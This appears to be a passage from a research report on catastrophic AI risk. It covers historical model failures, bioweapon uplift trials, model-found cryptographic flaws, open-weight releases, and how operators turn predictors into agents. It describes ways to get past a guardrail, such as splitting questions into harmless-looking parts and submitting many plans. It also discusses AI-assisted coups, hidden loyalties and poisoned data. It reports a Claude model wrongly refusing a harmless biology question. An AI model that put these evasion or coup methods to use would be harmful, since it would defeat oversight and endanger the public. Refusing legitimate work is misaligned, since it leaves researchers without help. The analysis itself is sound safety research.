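The five cases meet the four conditions for a catastrophic error (wide reliance, trust, speed and irreversibility) to different degrees.

| Case | How many relied on it | Trust | Time before the error was clear | Could people reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | One group, deciding for everyone downwind | High, with extra margins | Hours | Only limit it, by evacuation |
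| Northern cod | Officials setting limits for the whole stock | High enough to set catch limits | Years | Not within two decades |
| Credit ratings | Banks and investors in many countries | Very high | Years | Partly, with public money |
| KGB program | A few Soviet leaders | Uncertain | No clear test | Not if it had led to war |
| 1983 alarm | The Soviet command | Low, in Petrov's case | Minutes | Not if it had led to war |

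The cod collapse is the most surprising of these cases because it happened slowly. Officials had a new assessment every year and many chances to lower the catch limit. Those chances were of little use while the new data had the same bias as the old, which would happen if catch rates stayed high in the last good fishing grounds. Time helps people correct a model only if they use it to collect evidence that could show the model is wrong.

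The rating agencies had a similar problem, because they relied on their own earlier ratings. Petrov, by contrast, could check the satellite warning against ground radar and his own idea of how a war would begin. The doctors who used Epic's sepsis tool had an even better check, since they could examine the patient. Petrov's success alone doesn't prove that human judgement is a reliable safeguard, because a different officer might have passed on the warning that night.

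The upper limit on Bravo's yield covered the actual error because the designers had asked how large the explosion could possibly be. But the fallout forecasters only allowed for wider versions of the cloud they expected, so their safety margin was inadequate.

### Were the models really to blame?

A sceptic could say that people caused these disasters and merely used the models as an excuse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission supports part of this. It blamed the crisis on the collapse of a housing bubble that low interest rates, easy credit, weak regulation and bad mortgages had inflated. The rating agencies earned fees for every deal they rated, and banks could choose which agency to use, so an agency with stricter assumptions risked losing customers.

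One way to weigh the objection is to imagine each model had been right and everything else the same. With a correct fallout forecast, the organisers of Castle Bravo would have seen two inhabited atolls inside the danger area. They had worked to protect people from the fallout they expected, so they would probably have evacuated the islands or waited, which makes the model's error close to decisive.

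Better credit models would have prevented much of the harm, but not all of it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the trade in CDOs would not have worked without the rating agencies' approval, and that lenders would have sold fewer mortgages without that trade. But the agencies had reasons not to use better models, and when they improved their models in 2006, they left the old ratings in place.

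The cod case is harder to judge. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* reports wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but no such agreement about the cause of the final collapse. Crosbie blamed the collapse mainly on ecological factors, while two fisheries scientists, George Rose and Carl Walters, argued in 2019 that Canada's fisheries department had underestimated the role of overfishing. Lower stock estimates would at least have made the high catch limits harder to defend. Chisholm's *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse* examines how weak science helped to legitimise government policy, which suggests that some officials might have resisted better estimates.

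A correct KGB program would probably have made the least difference. A score of 65 might have reassured Soviet leaders a little, but they had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe that they believed could reach Moscow in about eight minutes.

The objection also casts doubt on whether the credit models were goal-free. No program at Moody's had the goal of pleasing banks. But if banks took their business to agencies with generous models, the market was selecting models partly for their effects on customers, which Bengio's rule on training forbids. Over time, this could produce a bias that nobody had programmed. The fallout model is a clearer example, since nobody gained from a forecast that put islanders in danger.

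These models needed human help to do harm, but that is weak evidence that models are safe. Customers who prefer certain answers and officials who have already made up their minds will also use future predictive models.

### None of them ended civilisation

These cases killed far fewer than tens of millions of people. Castle Bravo overexposed hundreds of islanders to radiation, and the number of deaths it caused is still disputed. The cod collapse ruined a regional industry. Millions of Americans lost their jobs, savings or homes in the financial crisis, but the government put trillions of dollars into the economy and the financial system survived. Nobody died in the two nuclear cases.

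None of these five cases killed anywhere near 20 million people. Survivors would have recorded an error that did, so its absence from history is evidence that societies can contain the errors of models. The absence of an error that ended civilisation means little, because nobody would be left to write about it. The evidence is also limited because five well-known cases are not a random sample of all the models that people have trusted.

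The nuclear cases also deserve more weight than their death toll suggests. If the 1983 alarm had a 1% chance of starting a war that would have killed 100 million people, the expected number of deaths was a million, far more than the other cases caused. These numbers are invented, and the true chance might have been much lower. But the outcome depended on one officer's judgement, so it gives little reason to be confident that the next such alarm will end safely.

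Circumstances unrelated to the quality of the models also limited the harm. Bravo's fallout landed on a thinly populated part of the Pacific. Canadians could eat other food when the cod ran out. In 2008 the government could still borrow enough to rescue the banks. The same errors could have done much more damage if the test site had been near a large city, or if a country had depended on one species for most of its food.

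### When the model is usually right

A better warning system would have made Petrov's decision harder. Suppose each night has a one in a million chance of a real attack, which the system would always detect, and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is only about 0.1%, so the officer should doubt it. If engineers reduce false alarms to one in ten million nights, that probability rises to about 91%. The officer now has good reason to believe the system, but about one alarm in eleven is still false, and believing a false one could help start a war.

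The improved system would produce far fewer false alarms, so it could still be much safer overall. It would be less safe if people trusted it so much that they removed the other checks. Suppose an old model is wrong about one grave decision in 100, and independent checks catch 90% of its mistakes. One decision in 1,000 then goes badly. If a new model is wrong about only one in 500, but its users have stopped checking, two decisions in 1,000 go badly. That is twice as many as before, even though the new model makes one-fifth as many mistakes.

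A good record can also come from easier questions than the one that matters. The ratings had been stable while house prices were rising, and the one earlier test of comparable size had seemed to show that most fallout stayed in the stratosphere. A general-purpose AI system could earn a good reputation by answering a billion everyday questions correctly, but that would reveal little about how well it forecasts an unprecedented explosion. People would need to know its record on rare and unfamiliar cases, and there may be very few of those to judge it by.

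The models in these cases each covered one subject, so an error about cod could not spread to banks or nuclear weapons. People also had knowledge that did not come from the models. If the fisheries officials, the rating agencies and the generals had all relied on one general predictor, a single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate how often things fail together, could have affected all three. Experts who had learned their subject from that predictor might not have caught the flaw.

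A more capable predictor might also have prevented several of these disasters. It could have identified the lithium reaction, compared catch rates with what biologists knew about shoals, or reported that the mortgage data contained no nationwide fall in house prices. Bengio's design is meant to use many theories instead of one, which should make such omissions less common. Whether the world would be safer depends on how many mistakes the predictor avoids and how many checks people give up. In the example with the two models, the new one would have to be wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions to make up for the checks its users had abandoned.

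## Does access to dangerous knowledge lead to mass harm?

When an AI provides hazardous knowledge, its answer can be correct and the damage depends on what somebody does with it, whereas a wrong forecast can do great damage even when everybody who acts on it means well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, therefore classes AI-assisted weapons as a danger that people cause on purpose with a model that works well. People disagree about how often this would happen and how many would die.

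### A drug model with its score reversed

In 2022, researchers who used an AI model to design drugs changed its scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the model had produced 40,000 toxic molecules, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

The model is a clear example of a system without goals, although the reversal might suggest otherwise because it resembles flipping the sign in a chess program. The model scored each molecule on a property that the molecule would have whether or not anyone ever made it, and nothing in the model selected molecules for what would happen to people. The researchers supplied the purpose by changing how it scored the molecules. The model was also narrow, which supports the argument in Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster.

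But the output was a list of predictions, and the researchers did not make the molecules. To kill tens of millions of people with one of the molecules, someone would have to manufacture it in huge quantities and spread it. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider the existing safeguards sufficient.

### How many attacks to expect

A simple product gives the expected number of successful attacks each year:

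expected attacks = people with access × share who would try × chance of success

Suppose 100 million people use an AI system, one in ten million of them would attempt a mass attack in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That makes ten attempts a year and 0.01 expected successes, or about one a century. If the system raises the chance of success to 1 in 10, about one attack a year would succeed, even though the number of attempts hasn't changed.

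AI clearly gives more people access to expert help. It may also raise the chance that an attack succeeds, which is what most experiments try to measure. It could even raise the share of people who try, if an attack looks feasible to some who would once have given up on the idea. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of computer attack and estimated that AI already increased the total risk in seven. More attackers, more attempts, better odds and greater damage all contributed to the increase, and no single factor dominated. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

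The share who would try is the least known of the three terms, and the figure of one in ten million is invented. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could, which would multiply the result by at least ten. Past cases don't settle how large the share is. Swiss life scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed out that there had been only one large-scale misuse of research in their field, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. But if attacks that kill thousands happened once a century on average, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 25 years. At four times that rate, the chance would still be 37%.

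Failed attempts are more informative. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) quotes a think tank's judgement that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the weapons are so hard to build and use. If that is right, attacks have been rare more from lack of ability than from lack of will, and ability is what AI is most likely to change.

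Not every attack would be a catastrophe, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the expected harm from each success. If one successful attack in 1,000 killed tens of millions of people, one successful attack a year would lead to such a catastrophe once every thousand years on average.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists to estimate the whole product directly. Their median estimate for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the risk would rise from about 3% to 14%. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and 100,000 deaths is a small fraction of what counts as a catastrophe in this report.

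### Written answers and laboratory work

Controlled trials measure uplift by giving some participants access to AI models and others access only to the internet. The results depend heavily on whether participants have to write something or make something.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks were questions and computer problems related to biosecurity, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting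 the full benefit of the models.

The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading mid-2025 models with their safety filters switched off. The novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without human instruction, to attempt tasks that together resembled producing a virus but used harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

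AI may still have helped. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at one core task, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Smaller laboratory trials are even less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten in which the AI group did slightly better.

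Most forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and experienced forecasters who did not yet know the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it to complete the core tasks. In an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers says that the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

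All of these gains are far smaller than the hundredfold increase in the example. If the whole chance of success rose 1.4-fold, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.01 to 0.014 a year. A 4.16-fold gain would raise it to about 0.04. But all these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and they tested only parts of the work an attack requires.

### Skill, materials and intent

An attacker has to succeed at every stage, and a model can improve only some of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 20% chance of using the weapon as intended. The overall chance is 1 in 1,000. If a model made the plan perfect, that chance would only double. If it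 made the laboratory work perfect too, the chance would rise to 1 in 25, because the attacker would still probably fail to get the materials or to use the weapon as intended.

Intent is a further bottleneck, because the few people who want to kill on this scale usually lack the skill to do it. Worries about amateurs also long predate language models. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treated it as a myth that home biology would put weapons within terrorists' reach.

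The main reply is that models increasingly supply the skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice rather than reading. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

A reanalysis of the large laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, supports them. It examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly, but only 12 of them (about 21%) had succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that just 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench among people with such a plan may have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had received bad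 advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. It would take a new trial to show whether novices now finish more of the work.

Other evidence on troubleshooting is mixed. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. But *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment from the records of 20 real research decisions, and the best agent met only about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. A novice probably couldn't give such hints, though an expert could.

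Machines could also replace some of the manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents carry out experiments that users request in ordinary language. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns, so the staff need the skill instead of the user. The staff could notice a suspicious request if checking requests is part of their job.

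### Help for people who already have some training

People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

Suppose nine of the ten attackers in the earlier example are novices with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the tenth is a trained biologist with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successful attacks is still about 0.01 a year, but the biologist accounts for over 90% of it. If AI makes the novices five times as likely to succeed, the total rises to about 0.015. If it instead makes the biologist five times as likely to succeed, the total rises to about 0.05. A trial that recruits only novices could therefore miss most of the danger.

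Developers' own assessments also suggest that the risk comes from people with some training or resources. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon, but it is not certain. It had concluded that an earlier version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

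There is a little evidence that trained people ask for such help. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The research may have had a peaceful purpose, so these cases don't prove intent. We can also infer little from five cases about the share of users who would attempt an attack, because nobody knows how many others Anthropic missed.

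### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that AI had found another kind of dangerous knowledge (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing models it had not yet released, and each independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. AI did not create these weaknesses, which were there from the start.

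The hazard depended on who learned of the weaknesses, not on the models' goals. Anyone who knew of them could try to exploit them, whether they had been found by an AI agent with its own goals, a predictive model with none or a human mathematician. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI said the encryption flaws their models found are not an immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency, which advises on protecting US government networks, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, since a serious flaw can take time to exploit, but outsiders cannot check because nobody has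 named the algorithms.

The decision to withhold details depended on how dangerous they were. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two other algorithms in detail, because the attacks did not affect any system in use. Publishing such results helps other researchers build stronger cryptography.

The December case shows that limiting access can work for a time. The finders were few, controlled the models, and wanted to keep the secret. Defenders also had a remedy ready, because newer encryption standards rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If somebody discovers how to make a deadlier virus, people can't replace their immune systems in the same way.

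The case also suggests that such secrets don't last. If two companies could find weaknesses separately, a third probably can too, and according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The companies also faced the problem that Bostrom imagined for Szilard, because they could not persuade people to switch without revealing that there was something to find. Switching would not protect old messages that somebody had already recorded if their secrecy depended on the affected algorithms. Meanwhile, the few companies and officials who have the knowledge gain an advantage, which is dangerous if they want power for themselves.

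### What open-weight models undo

Anthropic could restrict its findings because it had not released the model that produced them. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives up that control. The control matters even when the safeguards are good. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one test of misuse. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. If people had already downloaded the faulty version, OpenAI could not have corrected their copies. METR's essay similarly argues that a company can release a closed model and tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger, but only because the release is partly reversible.

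Restrictions also hinder honest users, whose requests are often hard to tell from harmful ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a harmless question about clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the open-weight models answered, and an expert scored the two best answers at 85% and an older Claude model's answer at 75%. One question is a very small test, but it illustrates how a restriction can stop a legitimate researcher while the same help remains available elsewhere.

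Suppose one person in 10 million attempts an attack each year, and vetted people are as likely to try as anyone else. If only 10,000 vetted people can use the best model, and it gives an attacker a 1 in 10 chance of success, we should expect one successful attack every 10,000 years. But if 100 million people can download a weaker model that gives a 1 in 20 chance, we should expect about one every two years. Releasing the best model to all of them would raise that to about one a year, so restricting it halves the danger. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to take a few months at most.

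Open-weight models also change the standard by which developers judge new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer Reflection tested whether its model gave novices more help in writing a dangerous plan than the open-weight model Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result and did not test whether the plans would work. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding the model would prevent little, but small increases add up over many releases. If each of ten releases raised the chance of success by 20% over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution modest, but the chance would have risen about sixfold.

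The delay from restrictions is most valuable if people use it to strengthen defences at the stages of an attack that don't depend on a model. If better checks on suppliers cut attackers' chance of getting materials from 20% to 2%, attackers would succeed a tenth as often, whether they used a restricted model, an open-weight one or a textbook.

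## How a human operator turns a predictor into an agent

Getting a dangerous recipe may take only one answer from a predictor, but winning an election or taking over a company takes many decisions in a row, and a predictor can help with each of them. If the person making those decisions follows the predictor's forecasts closely, the two together behave much like an agent, although the predictor still has no goals.

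### Ask, act, report, repeat

The operator names an outcome, G, and lists the actions open to her. She asks the predictor how probable G would be under each action, then takes the one with the highest probability. She adds what happened to her next question and repeats the process. As a formula, her choice is

a* = argmax over a of P(G | do(a), history)

Here argmax picks the action with the highest probability, and the history records everything she has done and seen so far. do(a) means that she takes the action deliberately, which can give a different probability from learning that somebody took it. For example, many companies that hire a rescue specialist go bankrupt, but mostly because they were already in trouble, so their failure rate is poor evidence about whether hiring one helps.

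Suppose a property developer wants the council to approve her hotel within a year. She asks the predictor about three actions, and asks again after the first one fails.

| Action | Chance of approval, round 1 | Chance of approval, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the plans to meet neighbours' objections | 40% | 35% |
| Advertise the jobs the hotel would bring | 30% | 25% |
| Back an ally for a seat on the planning committee | 55% | 10% |

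In the first round she backs the ally, but he loses the election. The next seat will come up too late to help much, so in the second round she revises the plans.

The 55% forecast already took this setback into account. The ally had an even chance of winning. Approval would have been 75% likely with him on the committee, and 35% likely without him if she then revised the plans. The average of the two is 55%. The predictor therefore has to forecast her later decisions, including those she will make on its advice. This lets her plan far ahead while asking about one step at a time. With three possible actions in each of 20 rounds, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, but she asks only 60 questions, one for each action in each round.

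The setback changed what she did but not what she was trying to achieve, which is typical of an agent. The predictor has no preference about the hotel, so somebody who secretly wanted the project to fail could use the same probabilities and pick the option with the lowest one each time, starting with the advertisements. This is like flipping the sign in the chess program, except that here the operator chooses whether to aim for high or low probabilities.

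In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having other software carry out the answers. The history included in each question would serve as the memory that the predictor lacks. They also acknowledge that a user could misuse the system directly, without such a loop, by asking for propaganda tailored to particular voters, for example. They suggest that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself, partly because hostile groups could turn goal-free systems into dangerous agents.

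### One plan or a loop

Even inside a loop, the predictor is easier to trust than a trained agent. The hotel developer can ask how likely her ally is to take bribes, and the predictor has no stake in the hotel and so no reason to lie. She can also stop using it at any time, and it won't resist. These advantages shrink if she writes a program that automatically takes the highest-scoring action, because the question about bribes will then be asked only if she thought to include it.

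On LessWrong, Matt MacDermott told a commenter that he was much less worried about someone asking an oracle for a single plan and following it than about a feedback loop of this kind. The commenter agreed that the single plan was plausibly safer, but was not certain.

The hotel example shows why the difference could be small. If the developer's fixed plan is only to back the ally, she has a 10% chance of approval if he loses and a 42.5% chance overall, compared with 55% for the loop. But adding the instruction "if he loses, revise the drawings" raises the plan's overall chance to 55% too. The loop does better only when something happens that the plan doesn't cover, and a very capable predictor could help her plan for many possibilities.

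Other people can read a written plan before anyone acts on it. This is a safeguard when the plan is short, but a plan with 20 steps and two possible results at each step has over a million paths, which is more than anyone will read.

### Why gaining power scores well

The developer did not want to run the council, but her best first move was to put a friend on one of its committees. The friend would also help with her next hotel and with most other things she might want from the town. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking a predictor for action plans could bring back instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as gaining power, that help with almost any aim. This could happen even though nobody trained the predictor with a reward.

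Avoiding correction can score well for the same reason. Suppose the council opens an inquiry into the developer's lobbying. The chance of approval is 20% if she cooperates and 35% if her lawyers delay the inquiry until after the vote. If she always takes the highest-scoring action, she will obstruct the inquiry, even though she didn't intend to when she set her goal.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, takes this reasoning further by arguing that the best plan for a goal makes the best use of the operator's resources, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could have people consult the tool constantly and do as it recommends.

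One reader objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. The essay's author accepted that the argument was clearest in a toy example and would need much more work to extend to real systems. The essay also suggests that the tool might hide a plan to create such an agent, but only if it had preferences of its own. An honest predictor would tell the operator the plan's consequences if asked.

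How much power-seeking appears in a loop depends on what the operator wants. Power is little help in descaling a boiler, but it is more useful when a goal is difficult, takes years or has opponents. Power-seeking also depends on whether the operator insists on the highest score. A developer who was content with a 40% chance would have revised her plans in the first round and left the committee alone.

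### A guardrail and the person who controls it

The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues withholds answers that carry too much risk, so it could block some of these plans. It estimates the probability that releasing an answer would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule. For example, a rule against "improper influence" over officials might or might not cover campaign donations. The guardrail should include the stricter reading in its estimate, even if the looser one suits the user.

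Suppose the harm is that one company gains control of the planning committee. The guardrail estimates a 1% chance of this if it withholds the score for backing the ally, and 20% if it releases the score. Releasing the score would raise the odds about 25-fold, so the guardrail withholds it. The developer is left with the option of revising the plans, which has a score of 40%. The refusal might still hint to her that the ally would have been effective.

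She could also split the question into harmless-looking parts, such as which streets have the most undecided voters and what worries them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow the guardrail to take a user's earlier questions into account. They also suggest giving each deployment a total risk budget that each answer uses up part of, but leave the details to future work. A budget for each customer would not stop someone who opened several accounts.

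A determined operator can find the guardrail's mistakes by submitting many plans. If she submits 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail catches 99% of them, ten get through. If no harmless plan would achieve her goal, every promising plan she receives is one that the guardrail got wrong. This can happen even if the predictor is honest, because her search selects for the guardrail's errors. Bengio and colleagues recommend that a guardrail be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that it reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises, where its estimates are least reliable.

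Withholding an answer can also be dangerous. A hospital that gets no forecast during an outbreak must still decide how many beds to prepare. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

The most serious weakness is that a person has to choose which harms count, set the threshold and keep the guardrail running. If a company offers the predictor as an online service, its guardrail can stop the hotel developer, because she cannot switch it off. The guardrail offers no protection against the company's own director, or against a government that takes over the company's computers. The 2026 paper lists the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in one actor as an example of harm. A president who controlled the system could remove it from the list. The safety bound would not prevent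 this, because it does not cover deliberate misuse.

The guardrail would be harder to remove if the company, a regulator and a court all had to approve any change, because an ambitious president would need to win over all three. This would protect people only while the three remained independent, and someone seizing power tries to end that kind of independence.

### When the operator wants to rule

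Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others, including the armed forces, then deploy. A small group could gain sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

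A predictor cannot replace soldiers, because that requires machines that act. But many other parts of a coup need only advice and prediction. These include choosing when to act, drafting a legal pretext, identifying likely opponents and deciding which officers to promote.

The choice of officers could greatly affect a coup's chance of success. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, each has an 80% chance of doing so, and they decide independently. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. Now suppose the leader uses a predictor to find the 20 most reliable officers among 200 and promotes them before the coup, so that humans still hold every command. If each has a 97% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them do is about 54%.

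The real gain would probably be smaller, because officers watch one another and often obey or refuse together. They may also hide their doubts if they know a predictor is assessing them. And a predictor cannot make anyone obey when the order comes.

The danger also depends on who else can use a predictor. If parliament, the courts and the press had one that was just as good, they could ask it which recent promotions made a coup more likely. This is a reason to fear a predictor that only one office can consult, no matter how carefully its designers have removed its goals.

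Someone can also secretly use a predictor without goals to serve their own interests. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could engineer the prior or the data so that an honest calculation leads to harmful advice. If a general removed every record of his own failures from the data, the predictor would overrate him without any intent to deceive. Inspecting the predictor would not reveal a hidden goal, because it would not have one.

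In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) fears that a few giant companies could absorb much of economic and social life, and then take over governments or be taken over by them. He also argues that people racing to build superhuman agents don't understand that such systems would take power from their owners instead of giving it to them. This risk should discourage a would-be ruler from building an agent, but not from building a predictor, which would never turn against him. In this respect, removing an AI's goals could make it more attractive to a tyrant.

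Aguirre nevertheless favours powerful AI tools over autonomous general-purpose agents, because he thinks people can govern the risks of tools as they govern those of other technologies. That is plausible when the operator is an ordinary company subject to an independent court, but governing those risks is much harder when the operator is the government.

### Why companies take the human out

Most people who turn a predictor into an agent will probably have a harmless aim, such as making their business run faster. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that users want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be driven to her destination than be given good directions.

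People also slow decisions down. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, improving the software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. The limit is often tighter. If a predictor takes one minute to assess a loan and an officer takes 59 minutes to review it, making the predictor instantaneous would save less than 2% of the time, while removing the officer would make the process 60 times as fast.

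At first the officer may be useful because she catches mistakes. Gwern describes how the human role changed in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, they increasingly lost because of their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A bank that saw the same pattern in its loan reviews would have a legitimate reason to remove the officer and act on the predictor's output automatically.

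Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, as well as acting faster, because they can choose which data to collect. An agent can also decline to act when acting would not help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument concerns performance, not safety, and designers can get some of the benefit without an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose calculating which experiment would most reduce the uncertainty between competing theories, then having people carry it out. An experiment is useless for choosing between two theories if they predict the same result, but it could settle the question if they predict opposite results. This method gives a predictor better data, but it doesn't speed up the people running the experiments.

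*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Aguirre estimates that companies could capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing workers instead of assisting them. A predictor used only for advice would leave most of that money with the workers.

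An operator can turn a predictor into an agent gradually, without anyone deciding to build one. A bank might first let its software approve small loans, then renew old ones, then contact customers who are late with a payment. Each step saves money and looks safe because the last one went well.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow this down. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, who would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a financial reason to keep a person in charge.

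Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose removing human approval saves a company $10 million a year but adds a 0.5% annual chance of a disaster that costs $4 billion. The expected harm to society is $20 million a year, twice what the company saves. But if the company is worth only $1 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year and it still gains by removing human approval. No company could pay more than a small part of the damages for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so governments would have to require human approval directly.

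## Is reliance on AI tools already weakening human control?

A rule that a person must approve every decision protects people only if the person can still judge the work without AI. Researchers have begun to measure whether people can do this, and how readily they defer to chatbots on what to believe and do. Economic statistics give a rougher idea of how much bargaining power workers still have.

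### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The tool only recognises patterns in images, so the study is a fair test of what happens when people rely on a system without goals.

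The equipment automatically switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics got the tool with similar ones in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At that rate, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

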